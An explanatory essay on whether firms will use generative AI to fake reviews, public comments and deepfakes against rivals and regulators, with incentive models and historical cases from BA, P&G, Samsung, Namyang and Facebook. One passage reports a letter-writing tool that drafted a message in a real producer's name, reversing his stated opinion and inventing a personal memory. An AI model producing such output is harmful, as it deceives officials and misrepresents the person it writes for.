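# Will Firms Use AI Fabrication Against Rivals and Regulators? Incentives, Record and Deterrents

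## What would a firm fake, and against whom?

Firms compete mainly on price and quality, and they argue with regulators mainly through lawyers, lobbyists and published evidence. Some also cheat. A firm may spread a false story about a competitor's product, or pay people to pose as ordinary citizens when a government agency asks for public comment on a new rule. Both practices are older than the internet, but generative AI, software that produces text, pictures, sound or video from a written request, makes them much cheaper. A few lines of instruction can produce a thousand differently worded letters from people who do not exist, or a recording of an executive saying things they never said. Whether firms will use the software this way is a hard question, and it is harder because people use the same few words for quite different acts.

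Synthetic media, the broadest term, covers text, images, audio or video that AI has made or altered, such as a furniture catalogue picture of a real sofa in an AI-drawn living room. The US standards agency NIST, in *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), uses "synthetic content" for much the same thing and notes that much of it is harmless. AI fabrication is synthetic media that somebody passes off as genuine, as when a restaurant posts an AI-written review under the name of an invented diner. It may be made with the same software as other synthetic media.

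A deepfake is a synthetic image, recording or video that falsely but convincingly shows a real person or event, such as a clip of a bank's chief executive announcing losses the bank never made. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines it as an image, sound recording or video, made or altered by AI, that resembles existing people, things, places or events and that somebody would wrongly take to be genuine or true. This definition excludes text, so a false letter or written review is not a deepfake. It is otherwise broad, because the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret "existing" to include people who merely could exist, and do not require any intention to deceive. One of the Commission's examples is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating the staff on the year's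 results. A count of business deepfakes based on this definition would therefore include a lot of material that nobody would call an attack. In ordinary usage, an invented person with a name, face or history who speaks for a hidden client is called a fake persona, not a deepfake.

Four other terms predate AI. Astroturfing is paid advocacy made to look like spontaneous public opinion, as when a developer pays actors to cheer for a building project at a council meeting. A front group is an organisation that presents itself as independent while serving an undisclosed sponsor. A well-known example is the Advancement of Sound Science Coalition, which the tobacco company Philip Morris and the public relations firm APCO set up in 1993. Manufactured doubt is a sponsored effort to make strong evidence look uncertain in order to delay regulation or liability. The coalition engaged in it when it tried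 to discredit a US government report that had identified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer. Disparagement is a false statement that damages a competitor's product or business, such as a bakery's claim that the bakery across the street has rats.

### Four things a campaign can lie about

One campaign can fit several of these terms, so it helps to ask what is false in each campaign. The lie can be about the event (what happened), the speaker (who is talking), the number of speakers, or the sponsor (who ordered or paid for the message).

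A campaign whose message is entirely true can still lie on any of the points other than events. Rijo (2026) makes this point about astroturfing in *Explaining astroturfing*, an explainer for marketers. A thousand letters against a badly drafted rule may be right about the rule and still mislead the official who reads them, if one consultant wrote them all. Lies about how many people hold a view matter a great deal in politics. Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, examined how people use AI to shape opinion in India and Taiwan. They found that those defending Taiwan against such campaigns saw outright deception as only one part of a wider effort to distort how common a view seems. AI helped the campaigners work across languages and evade human and automated detection.

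Suppose an electric bicycle maker faces a strong rival and a safety regulator who wants to restrict its batteries. Five hypothetical cases show how the test works.

| Case | Event | Speaker | Number of speakers | Sponsor | AI fabrication? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm runs an advert with an AI-made cyclist, and labels it as AI | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest | No |
| A real customer writes to the regulator and has a chatbot tidy the prose | Honest | Honest | Honest | Honest | No |
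| The firm's consultant sends the regulator an AI-written letter in a real cyclist's name, without consent | Depends on the letter | False | Inflated by one | Hidden | Yes |
| The firm posts an AI-written review by an invented customer whose rival bicycle caught fire | False | False | Inflated by one | Hidden | Yes |
| The firm circulates a cloned voice of the rival's chief executive admitting that the batteries are unsafe | False | False | Honest | Hidden | Yes |

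The labelled advert is the easy case, but it could still mislead buyers if the AI picture made the bicycle look better than the real one. The European Commission would count such a picture as a deepfake, but it normally would not count a picture of a real car in front of an AI-made background. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required professional users to disclose deepfakes. Some creators also disclose to protect themselves. Daepp and colleagues found that Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce legal and reputational risks.

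The polished letter is harder to classify, because polishing can become ghostwriting. The Commission's rules on which AI output needs a machine-readable mark exempt spelling, grammar and minor stylistic fixes, but not rewriting that changes style, structure and meaning. The same distinction is sensible for letters to officials, though the rules weren't written with them in mind.

A real incident from August 2026 shows how far past that line a writing tool can go. An archival film producer wrote in The Contrarian about using the website of Neighbors for Strong Communities, a group urging Californians to write to their state attorney general in favour of a film-studio merger. The producer typed 14 words thanking the attorney general for working to block it. The resulting draft included the producer's name, email address and postcode, asked the attorney general to drop his opposition, and added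 a memory of struggling to find work that the producer had never supplied. If sent, the letter would have attributed an invented experience and an opposing opinion to a real, identifiable person. The group's co-founder Tanner Kelly, who also founded the company that supplies the software, calls the letters "AI-assisted" and says the tool helps people tell their real stories. Users can review a draft before they send it. This is one account by an opponent of the merger, who typed in a view that the site plainly did not expect, so it does not show how well the drafts matched the opinions of people who favoured the deal. It does suggest that the tool's conclusion was fixed in advance.

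The unauthorised letter is a fabrication because the cyclist never consented to it. Even if the cyclist agreed with every word, the regulator would be counting a person who never spoke. California has a similar law. According to the California State Assembly's summary, a bill the governor signed on 13 July 2026 forbids companies that employ lobbyists from creating a false impression of public support or using a person's name without permission. Under the test, these are lies about the number of speakers and about the speaker.

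A firm may well find it more tempting to fake a customer review of a rival than to clone the voice of the rival's chief executive, even though the cloned voice looks much more serious. The executive can deny a recording within hours. A fake review is harder to refute because no real customer exists to deny writing it, and the rival has to search its own sales records to become even fairly sure that the customer is invented.

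The test applies equally whether the firm or a contractor ran the software. The law can be more lenient. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that only commissions an advertising agency, and does not decide whether or how the agency uses AI, is not responsible for labelling the result. That may be a fair way to assign a labelling duty, but it would be far too narrow for judging what firms do, since the client pays for the campaign and benefits from it. To attribute a deceptive campaign to a client, an outsider needs evidence that the client ordered or paid for it.

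### Rivals and regulators

A firm that spreads a lie about a rival has to convince people the rival depends on, who are free to take their business or money elsewhere. An invented battery fire would be meant to frighten customers, and a forged internal memo about a coming recall would be aimed at investors. A rumour that the rival cannot pay its bills would be aimed at suppliers, who might then demand cash in advance.

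A firm that attacks a regulator wants to change or delay an official decision, such as a rule, a merger ruling or a penalty. Delay alone can be worth a lot, because every month without the battery rule is another month of sales. The lie need not fool the official, since one who already favours an outcome can cite fake support without believing in it. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some traffic over other traffic. It received 22 million public comments. According to a California Legislature bill analysis, the New York Attorney General later concluded that nearly 18 million were fake, and that contractors hired by the broadband industry had submitted over 8.5 million of the total. According to an article in The Contrarian, the industry's campaign was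 meant to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover".

The merger in the letter-writing incident is an example of the other kind of official decision. *Attorney General Bonta Files Lawsuit to Block $110 Billion Warner Bros./Paramount Merger* (2026) announced that a coalition of 12 attorneys general had sued on 13 July 2026 to stop Paramount Skydance from buying Warner Bros. Discovery. In August, Neighbors for Strong Communities began texting Californians, asking them to press the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, over jobs that the state might lose. The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026) reported that the group was formed in June and refused to name its donors, and that a campaign group opposing the merger accused it of being a corporate astroturf operation. Kelly denied the charge, said that the campaign ran independently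 of Paramount, and pointed to hundreds of real participants. Warner Bros. Discovery denied paying for the texts, and Paramount did not respond to The Intercept. By 21 September Bonta had reached a deal with Paramount, which infuriated the merger's opponents, as Common Dreams' *‘Massive Betrayal’* (2026) reported. Neither The Intercept nor The Contrarian established who funded the group or showed that the messages influenced the deal. The four-part test therefore has no answer yet on the sponsor, and calling the group a front would go beyond the evidence.

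Self-promotion, in which a firm fakes praise for itself, uses the same tools as attacks on rivals and is easy to mistake for them. AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026) reports that Singapore's competition and consumer regulator alleges one provider sold fake review services to about 100 businesses, using AI-written reviews, reviewers recruited and paid through Telegram, and a dashboard where clients could manage their ratings. Fake praise hurts competitors because a bought five-star average pushes honest firms down the list, but a café that buys praise has not shown that it would falsely accuse a rival of food poisoning.

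In fraud against the firm, the company is the victim. NIST warns that criminals can use cloned voices to mislead staff into making fraudulent payments, and *The Generative AI Paradox* (2026) describes attackers who imitate executives on voice or video calls, sometimes with several fake participants at once to make the request look normal. The fake may be the same cloned chief executive as in the bicycle example, but here a thief uses it to deceive the executive's own employees. Such cases show that a cloned voice can fool people who know the speaker, but they provide almost no evidence about whether a competitor would order one.

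### What kind of evidence can answer "how likely"?

Past cases show what firms did when fakery took more labour, whom they hired and what they hoped to gain. In 2017, before AI made it easy, contractors working for the broadband industry faked public support on a huge scale. The size of the penalties also matters, because a calculating firm will weigh the gain against the chance of getting caught and the loss if it is. Experiments can show whether readers notice a fake or change their minds because of it, but not whether a company would choose to produce one.

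Measured rates of fabrication would be the best evidence, but they are hard to find. For business reviews, Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026) came about as close as anyone has in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*. They studied 13.8 million Trustpilot reviews written in 2023 and 2024, focusing on the week after OpenAI cut its prices or released a new model. They compared verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, with unverified ones, which are easier to fake. After these events, the unverified reviews became more negative relative to the verified ones, with more one-star and fewer five-star ratings. The researchers think firms targeting competitors are a plausible explanation. But the data do not identify the writers, and genuine customers who found it easier to write complaints with a better chatbot might produce a similar pattern.

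Lerman and colleagues describe their estimate as a lower bound on AI activity. Their method detects only the change that follows a new model or price cut, so it would miss a firm that faked reviews at a steady pace. They also did not see the reviews that Trustpilot had already deleted. Trustpilot reports that it removes about 6% of reviews as fake and that automated systems find about 82% of those.

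That missing material points to a problem with all evidence of this kind, which includes only the fakes that were caught. Trustpilot deleted the fake reviews it detected, but others are still on the site, and nobody has counted them. The known smears and letters to regulators are also only the ones that were exposed. Researchers have tried to estimate how much corporate misconduct goes undetected in general, but we can't work out that number from a list of exposed campaigns alone.

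The list is also unlikely to be a fair sample. Campaigns that reach it were probably clumsier or larger than average, or involved somebody who talked. The record probably overstates the share of stolen names, because thousands of real people may discover their names under letters they never wrote, while invented people can't complain. A list that included every allegation would also contain some honest campaigns, since an accusation of astroturfing is easy to make and the accuser usually has a side in the dispute.

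If no one has caught a firm cloning a rival's chief executive, firms may be avoiding the tactic or using it undetected. Avoidance is the more likely explanation for recordings that circulate in public, because the executive would know the recording was fake and have good reason to say so. For reviews by invented customers, the absence of known cases is much weaker evidence of restraint.

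## When does faking pay?

A firm that posts a fake customer review risks being caught, even if it expects nobody to notice. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, the economist Gary Becker (1974) argued that people commit an offence when they expect to do better from it than from other uses of their time and money. In his account, offenders may have the same motives as other people but face different benefits and costs. Becker meant the theory to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, and it also fits a firm considering whether to fake a review or a thousand letters to a regulator.

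### The break-even chance of exposure

Let G be what the firm gains if the lie works, such as the profit on customers who leave a rival, and let s be the chance that it works. Making and spreading the lie costs c. Let p be the chance that somebody discovers the lie and also ties it to the firm. L is everything the firm then loses, including fines, damages, legal fees, lost sales and any profit it has to hand back. The expected penalty is p times L, and faking pays if

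sG > c + pL

Solving for p gives the chance of exposure at which the firm breaks even:

p* = (sG − c) / L

If the real chance of exposure, p, is lower than this, the firm gains on average. A rival who knows that a review is fake but cannot trace it does not raise p.

The numbers in this example are invented. A smear has a 30% chance of winning the firm $2 million, so the expected gain is $600,000. The chance of exposure is 5%. The smear costs $500,000 to make by hand and $20,000 with AI. The small firm has $10 million to lose and the large firm has $200 million.

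| | Small firm, by hand | Small firm, with AI | Large firm, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain (sG) | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost (c) | $500,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected penalty (pL) | $500,000 | $500,000 | $10,000,000 |
| Average result | −$400,000 | +$80,000 | −$9,420,000 |
| Break-even chance of exposure | 1% | 5.8% | 0.29% |

With the cheaper tool, the small firm can expect to profit from faking instead of losing money, although the law, the prize and the risk of exposure are unchanged. For the large firm, the $480,000 saving is small next to an expected penalty of $10 million. It would come out ahead only if the chance of exposure were below about 0.3%.

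So cheap AI should tempt small, obscure firms first, because they have little reputation to lose and a court can't take more than they own. If the small firm had only $3 million to lose, the AI smear would pay at any chance of exposure below about 19%. Small firms' limited assets also restrict how far heavy fines can make up for weak detection. Becker showed that if offenders care only about the average result, a government can save money by catching few of them and punishing those few severely, since a 1% chance of losing $10 million deters them as much as a 10% chance of losing $1 million. A firm with few assets can't pay the severe fine, so the authorities have to catch more firms like it to deter them.

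Large firms should respond mainly to how hard the act is to trace to them. If using contractors and a front group cuts the large firm's chance of exposure from 5% to 0.2%, its expected penalty falls to $400,000 and the smear earns $180,000 on average.

The example unrealistically gives both firms the same prize. A large firm may have far more to gain, for instance if a campaign delays an expensive rule by a year. With $100 million at stake, the expected gain is $30 million against an expected penalty of $10 million, and the firm profits whether the campaign costs $20,000 or $500,000. Faking was worthwhile for such a firm even before AI, which may partly explain why the broadband industry's contractors faked millions of public comments in 2017.

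AI could also change s and p, though the direction is harder to predict. If software writes the letters, fewer people know about the campaign and could reveal it. But a firm that can fake cheaply may do it repeatedly. If each of ten campaigns carries an independent 5% risk of exposure, there is about a 40% chance that at least one is exposed. Readers who meet more fakes may also believe less of what they read, which lowers s for everybody.

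*Coordinated Incentives in AI-Generated Misinformation Governance* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) models how AI companies choose between producing true and false information. In the model, the effect of a fine is proportional to the share of regulators who actually regulate, and the effect of a damaged reputation is proportional to the share of users who rely on the information. The paper concludes that honest production becomes stable only when fines, rewards, lost reputation and user demand together pass certain thresholds. The model covers companies that make AI, not firms that might use it against a rival, but in both cases even a large fine adds nothing to the expected penalty if nobody imposes it.

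### What a firm gains by hurting a rival

The firm could also spend its $20,000 on a better product. Sabotage becomes attractive when rewards depend on who comes out ahead. Lazear (1989) studied this among employees in *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics*. Workers whose pay depends on comparison with their colleagues have a reason to be uncooperative, and Lazear argued that an employer can reduce the problem by narrowing pay gaps.

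*Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) reviews the economics of sabotage in sport, war, elections and marketing. A contestant can raise its chance of winning by performing better or by making a rival perform worse. It will keep sabotaging until a little more would add as much to its costs, including effort, concealment and punishment if caught, as to its expected winnings. A bigger gap between winning and losing, or a lower cost of sabotage, therefore encourages more of it. In one example from the 1890s, John H. Patterson of the National Cash Register Company employed salesmen to follow his rivals' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders.

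Most of the field evidence comes from sport, because hardly anybody records sabotage elsewhere. When Spanish football raised the number of points for a win, teams fielded more attackers but also more defenders, and they committed more fouls. Higher-ranked competitors at judo world championships faced more illegal blocking moves. Chowdhury and Gürtler note that in contests with three or more players, the others often concentrate their sabotage on the strongest, so a market leader should expect more smears than a struggling firm. I would be cautious about applying these results to companies, because most online reviews have no equivalent of a judo referee.

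A dishonest firm also gains less from attacking a rival when the market is crowded. If only two electric bicycle makers serve a town, a buyer whom a fake battery fire scares away from one will probably go to the other. If ten serve it, the faker shares those buyers with eight other firms but bears all the cost and risk itself. Fake praise brings the extra customers to the firm that bought it, so in a crowded market a dishonest firm has more reason to inflate its own ratings than to attack any one competitor.

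A smear can pay even if the rival stays in business. Salop and Scheffman (1983) argue in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit at once by making its competitors' costs rise, because they cut output and the market price goes up. The firm gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost does. Selling below cost to drive competitors out, by contrast, loses money now in the hope of profits later. Suppose a firm starts a rumour about fires that forces rival bicycle makers to pay for extra testing and insurance, and the market price rises by $30. If the rumour costs the firm $5 for each bicycle it sells, it earns $25 more on each.

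Salop and Scheffman wrote about boycotts, exclusive contracts and similar tactics, not lies, but one of their examples also applies to deceiving regulators. A compulsory product standard may shut out competitors while costing a dominant firm almost nothing. A firm that already meets a strict battery standard might therefore fake public demand for more regulation, and an official who assumed that companies always lobby against rules would suspect the wrong ones.

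### Does competition make it worse?

Two firms can end up faking even if both would prefer an honest market. Suppose each earns $1 million a year when both are honest. If only one fakes, it earns $1.3 million and its victim earns $500,000. If both fake, customers distrust them both and each earns $700,000. Each firm earns more by faking, whatever the other does, so both fake and earn less than if both were honest. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Here, an expected penalty above $300,000 a year would make honesty the better choice for each firm.

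Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, described how competition spreads bad conduct. If one shoemaker cuts its costs by hiring children, it can lower its prices, and the others must follow or lose business. Shleifer assumes that owners value ethical conduct but choose less of it as their incomes fall. Public appeals therefore work better on a company such as Nike, which earns extra profit from its name, than on a subcontractor that barely survives. His closest parallel to faking is earnings manipulation. During the technology boom, firms that exaggerated their profits could raise money more cheaply, which put honest firms at a disadvantage. He still expects competition to improve ethics in the long run, because it makes societies richer and so more willing to pay for ethical behaviour.

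The best direct evidence comes from car emissions tests, which New York State licenses private garages to run at a fixed price. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the garage the following year, so a garage that failed a car risked losing repair business. Pass rates were about 0.07 percentage points higher for each additional competitor within 0.2 miles. Because only 7% of cars failed, that amounts to roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that should have failed.

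Two comparisons suggest that this was cheating rather than a difference in the cars. Garages that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, did not become more lenient when other garages were nearby. Competition also had a larger effect on model years whose tests were easier to manipulate. New garages were the most lenient, which fits the idea that firms with few customers and little reputation are the first to cheat. Audits and complaints in 2010 led the state to revoke 66 licences and suspend 109, about one penalty for every 40 audits.

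A driver who got a lenient test wanted to pass and had no reason to complain, whereas a fake review misleads customers and injures a competitor who has a strong reason to investigate. The garages show that businesses will break rules for fairly small advantages when detection is unlikely, but they do not show that competition would push the same owners to make up a story about a fire at a rival garage.

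Other research finds that competition restrains misconduct. *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) found that firms did worse in their product markets after misconduct, but the effect was significant only where they faced competitive pressure. Firms under such pressure also spent more on safety and had lower injury rates. Theoretical results are mixed too. Thanassoulis (2022) showed that markets with many small firms are not vulnerable to misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by finding a niche, or if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response. Dewatripont and Tirole (2022), in *The Morality of Markets*, found that intense competition does not drive out the ethics of suppliers who judge an act by its consequences, though it may lower the standards of unusually ethical suppliers and non-profits.

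Differences in whether customers find out and whether they mind probably explain much of the disagreement. New York drivers wanted leniency, so garages competed to supply it. Bicycle buyers do not want to be lied to about batteries, and a rival that can prove who lied can win them over. But if nobody can trace the lie, customers cannot punish the firm responsible, so competition increases the temptation to lie without increasing the penalty.

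### Why industries attack regulators together

A lie about one competitor mainly benefits the firm that tells it, but weakening a rule benefits every firm it would cover. Suppose a battery rule would cost each of ten manufacturers $2 million, and a $1 million campaign has a 30% chance of stopping it. No single firm would pay for the campaign, because its own expected gain is only $600,000. If the ten split the cost through a trade association, each pays $100,000. The association also distances its members from the campaign, and because it sells nothing to the public, it has few sales to lose if the campaign is exposed.

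Companies have long shared the cost of advocacy in this way. *Astroturf* (Lyon and Maxwell, 2004) gives the example of People for the West!, which described itself as a grassroots campaign but received 96% of its 1992 funding from corporate sponsors. These included several mining companies that wanted to keep an 1872 law allowing them to acquire public land for $5 an acre. Cheap AI might make such pooling less necessary. If the battery campaign cost $20,000 instead of $1 million, one manufacturer could profitably run it alone.

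Lyon and Maxwell built a model that explains why officials pay attention to letters they know an industry could have bought. An official must decide how strict a rule should be without knowing how much harm the firm's project will do. The firm wants a lax rule whatever the harm, so the official learns nothing from its lobbying. The official can learn more from a citizens' group that leans towards the firm, because the group knows the facts and has to spend its own time and money to lobby. It will lobby if the harm is small and a strict rule would be a bad mistake, but not if the harm is large and it has less to complain about. The firm spoils the signal from the group's lobbying by secretly paying it to lobby when the harm is large.

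In an invented example, the harm is either 2 or 10, with equal chances, and the official wants the strictness of the rule to match it. The firm's cost is the square of the rule's strictness. An official who trusts the group sets the rule at 2 when it lobbies and at 10 when it does not. An official who cannot tell which level of harm is real sets it at 6. This confusion cuts the firm's cost from 100 to 36 when the harm is 10, but raises it from 4 to 36 when the harm is 2. On average the firm pays 36 instead of 52, before counting the secret payments and the risk that the official discovers them.

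The official can defend against this by auditing some lobbyists for hidden funding. In the model, an audit always uncovers the payment, and the official then sets the strict rule. There is no fine, so a firm that is caught loses only what it paid the group, because it would have faced the strict rule anyway. Because the firm risks so little, only frequent audits deter it.

The model also suggests how AI could make the official's job harder. Suppose the group in the example prefers a rule 5 points laxer than the official does. If lobbying costs the group 56 in the model's units, the official has to audit half of all lobbying to keep the firm honest. If the cost falls to 28, the official has to audit three quarters. Below 16, the group would lobby even when the harm was 10 and nobody was paying it, so the official would learn nothing from its letters. Lyon and Maxwell published the model 18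 years before ChatGPT, and applying it to AI is an inference from their equations. By that inference, software that makes letters almost free to write can reduce their value as evidence even if every letter is honest.

Lyon and Maxwell conclude that compulsory disclosure of the payments would benefit officials but would not solve the whole problem. A firm can still openly pay a critical group to change its lobbying, a tactic they call the "bear hug", or reduce the harm it causes just enough to keep critics from lobbying. Both tactics leave officials less informed without any fakery.

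### What holds firms back

The basic formula leaves out retaliation, which can restrain faking. If the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma meet every year and the victim responds by faking too, the firm that started it gains $300,000 in the first year and then loses $300,000 in every later year. Only a firm that badly needs cash now or expects to leave the market soon should accept that. Regulators can also respond later, since an official whom a firm has deceived may decide its next permit.

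But the victim has to know whom to blame. This is easy in a market with two firms, and a business can act on a suspicion that would not satisfy a court. In a market with ten, the victim may guess wrong and attack an innocent competitor. AI makes retaliation cheaper, which strengthens the threat but also makes a mistaken feud cheaper to wage.

Faking can also damage the credibility of a whole industry. In the numerical version of the astroturf model, officials who expect paid lobbying set the rule at 6 even when the harm is only 2, so firms with a good case suffer for the dishonesty of others. This is a weak deterrent for a single firm, which decides whether to cheat once it knows that its own case is bad. A trade association that deals with the same officials repeatedly has more reason to protect its reputation, but the fake comments from the broadband industry's contractors suggest that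 this is not always enough.

Many managers never make a calculation like the one above. Becker wrote that his theory does not assume perfect knowledge or "lightning-fast calculation". It assumes only that offences become rarer when exposure is more likely or punishment is heavier. The owners of New York garages probably did not work out a break-even chance of exposure, yet they passed more cars when a competitor was nearby.

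A more serious difficulty is that the person who decides may not bear the firm's losses. A sales manager whose bonus depends on beating a competitor may keep the bonus and change jobs before anybody exposes the smear, even if it costs the employer millions. Such a manager might fake even when the firm can expect to lose money by it. The formula also omits owners' reluctance to lie, which makes faking less likely. Many owners would refuse even if they were sure of getting away with it. The break-even chance therefore identifies firms with a motive to fake, and far fewer firms will actually do so.

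## What have firms done to damage rivals?

Several companies with a great deal to lose have attacked rivals dishonestly. If they weighed the risk, they must have expected a large gain or a very small chance of exposure. The best-documented cases from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022 come from the airline, soap, phone, milk and social media industries, and in most of them the attacker used an agency.

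### False stories about a rival

In July 1991 Virgin Atlantic, Richard Branson's airline, moved its main base and began competing more directly with British Airways (BA). Hostile rumours about Branson circulated, and BA staff illicitly read Virgin's flight and passenger information in a computerised reservation system. By October, according to the Macau Daily Times, Branson had gathered evidence of what became known as the "dirty tricks" campaign. In December he set out his allegations in an open letter to BA's non-executive directors. BA and its chairman, Lord King, replied that Branson had made them up to get publicity, so he sued for libel.

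BA settled in January 1993, after an insider had given evidence to Virgin's side. The Independent reported that BA paid £500,000 to Branson and £110,000 to his airline, and legal costs added up to £3 million. Cayman Compass' *King apologises to Virgin* (1993) reported that King apologised publicly and that BA set up a board committee to oversee a new code of conduct. BA paid because it had lied in claiming that Branson was lying. If it had ignored his letter, he would have needed a different legal route to get the snooping and the rumours into court.

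The Independent's *Flying by the seat of his pants* noted that, after the settlement, the two sides still disagreed about the extent of the dirty tricks and the seniority of those who knew about them. A public relations consultant who had worked for BA sued the author and publisher of the book *Dirty Tricks* because he thought it accused him of knowingly spreading false rumours. His case reached the Court of Appeal in 1996, according to the law chambers 5RB.

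False rumours circulated from at least 1981 that the logo of Procter & Gamble (P&G), the American maker of soap and other household goods, was a satanic symbol. The logo showed a bearded man in the moon facing 13 stars. In a later version of the story, P&G's president had told a national talk show that the company gave part of its profits to the Church of Satan. The president had made no such appearance. Distributors for Amway, a direct-selling company whose products compete with P&G's, spread the story through a shared voicemail system, and P&G sued in 1995. Insurance Journal's *Procter & Gamble Wins $19 Million in Lawsuit Over Satan Rumors* (2007) reported that a jury in Salt Lake City ordered four former distributors to pay $19.25 million.

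Nobody proved that the four had invented the story. One of them, Randy Haugen, told reporters that he had forwarded another person's account and then circulated a retraction, according to WWRN's *Procter & Gamble wins $19 million in Satanism suit*. Three jurors later alleged that the jury had found no damage to P&G and had instead calculated a sum for legal fees by counting the company's lawyers in the courtroom, according to Claims Journal's *Procter & Gamble Defends Jury Award in Satanism Case* (2007). The judge refused a new trial and said there was ample evidence that the lie had affected sales. Although the law allowed him to triple the award to $57.75 million, he declined, according to The Salt Lake Tribune's *The devil you say?* (2008).

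Samsung ran a more organised campaign in Taiwan. The Taipei Times (2013) reported that from 2007 to 2012 Samsung's public relations company, OpenTide Taiwan, paid people to post on a phone forum without disclosing the payment. They answered criticism of Samsung's phones, introduced new models and compared them with rivals' phones, including those of Taiwan's HTC. Elmer-DeWitt (2013), in *Samsung fined $340,000 for astroturfing in Taiwan*, wrote that Samsung's subsidiary had admitted hiring students to post fake test results and false reports that an HTC phone was "constantly crashing".

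The Register (2013) reported that the campaign came to light when internal documents appeared on a website called TaiwanSamsungLeaks. Taiwan's Fair Trade Commission then traced about 200 accounts and found that OpenTide had paid the writers, some of whom confessed. Samsung could not plausibly claim ignorance, because OpenTide had sent it weekly and monthly reports on how many articles had been posted and what future ones should argue. The commission fined Samsung NT$10 million ($340,000), OpenTide NT$3 million and a subcontractor NT$50,000. The maximum fine was NT$25 million. Elmer-DeWitt compared Samsung's fine with its $5.3 billion marketing budget. The fine was less than 0.01 per cent of that budget.

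The commission fined Samsung for hiding who paid the writers. Elmer-DeWitt described the fine as a punishment for defaming a rival, but the commission's spokesman said the commission could not call the posts defamatory because HTC had refused to clarify the writers' allegations.

The South Korean company Namyang Dairy Products had a history of attacking its competitor Maeil Dairies. Daum's *Namyang Dairy at center of controversy again for badmouthing rival* (2020) lists two earlier incidents. In 2009, six Namyang employees faced a lawsuit over online rumours that Maeil put animal-feed ingredients in its baby food. In 2013, Maeil sued a Namyang salesperson who had told a buyer that Maeil's powdered milk contained a harmful substance.

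The third and best-documented campaign began in early 2019. Staff at a public relations agency paid by Namyang set up 50 accounts and posted about 70 messages and comments, some of them in a mothers' community with 2.8 million members. The posts complained that Maeil's milk tasted of iron and warned that it came from near a nuclear power plant. Maeil went to the police that April, and they traced the accounts to the agency through IP addresses. When the story broke in May 2020, Namyang apologised but blamed an employee who had seen nothing wrong with the posts, since one of Maeil's ranches was 4 kilometres from a nuclear plant.

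Prosecutors did not accept that the staff had acted alone. In September 2021 they sought fines of 30 million won (about $25,000) for Namyang's chairman, Hong Won-sik, 10 million won for each of two employees and 7 million won for the head of the agency (Choi, *Prosecutors Summarily Indict Hong Won-sik, Chairman of Namyang Dairy Products, and Employees*). They also charged the company itself. They chose fines over a full trial partly because Maeil had withdrawn its complaint.

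By then Namyang had officially apologised to Maeil, soon after the investment firm Hahn & Co struck a deal to buy the owning family's controlling stake for 310.7 billion won, according to Asia Economy's *Namyang Dairy Takes Reform Measures, Official Apology for 'Maeil Dairy Defamation Comments'*. The family's loss of the company should not be attributed to the smear, because weeks before the deal Namyang had caused a bigger scandal by claiming that one of its yogurts suppressed COVID-19.

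The Chinese security-software company Qihoo 360 used a free program to spread false claims about QQ, the messaging service of its rival Tencent. The program, offered to QQ users as protection, ran a supposed check of QQ, warned in red letters that it had serious health problems, and listed the absence of Qihoo's own security software as a danger. According to JETRO's *2014 年中国法院 10 大知识产权案件简介*, a Chinese-language summary of leading intellectual-property cases, the Guangdong High Court found that Qihoo had deliberately fabricated and spread false facts. The court ordered Qihoo to apologize publicly and pay 5 million yuan in compensation and costs. Qihoo appealed to the Supreme People's Court and lost.

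### Hiding the sponsor

Facebook's two best-known campaigns against rivals relied more on hiding who had paid for the message than on false claims. In May 2011 an employee of Burson-Marsteller, a public relations firm hired by Facebook, emailed the online privacy blogger Christopher Soghoian to ask whether he would write an article attacking Google. The article was to target Social Circle, a feature that added material from people's online connections to their search results. Soghoian asked who the client was and published the emails when the employee would not tell him. A colleague pitched the same story to USA Today, but the newspaper found it largely untrue, according to Techdirt's *Facebook Caught Hiring PR Firm To Smear And Attack Google* (2011), and reported on the campaign instead.

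At first, outsiders didn't know who Burson-Marsteller's client was, and most people guessed Microsoft or Apple. If Google had retaliated based on those guesses, it would have hit the wrong company. Then the journalist Dan Lyons worked out that the client was Facebook, which admitted it. *Facebook-Google rivalry intensifies with PR fiasco* (Ortutay, 2011) reported Facebook's defence that it had never authorised a smear and only wanted to prompt investigations of Social Circle, though it should have made its own role clear. *Burson-Marsteller says it shouldn't have pitched negative Google stories secretly for Facebook* (Olivarez-Giles, 2011) published the full statement in which the firm blamed its client for asking to stay anonymous but conceded that it should have turned the job down on those terms.

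By 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, had hired Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm, to campaign against TikTok. Targeted Victory engaged dozens of local public relations firms across the United States. *Facebook paid a GOP consulting firm to malign TikTok* (2022), a Washington Post investigation carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, quoted internal emails from the campaign, including one in which a staff member hoped for headlines about TikTok becoming "the most harmful social media space for kids". Targeted Victory helped place opinion articles and letters in regional newspapers and circulated a document called "Bad TikTok Clips" for local operatives to promote in their own areas.

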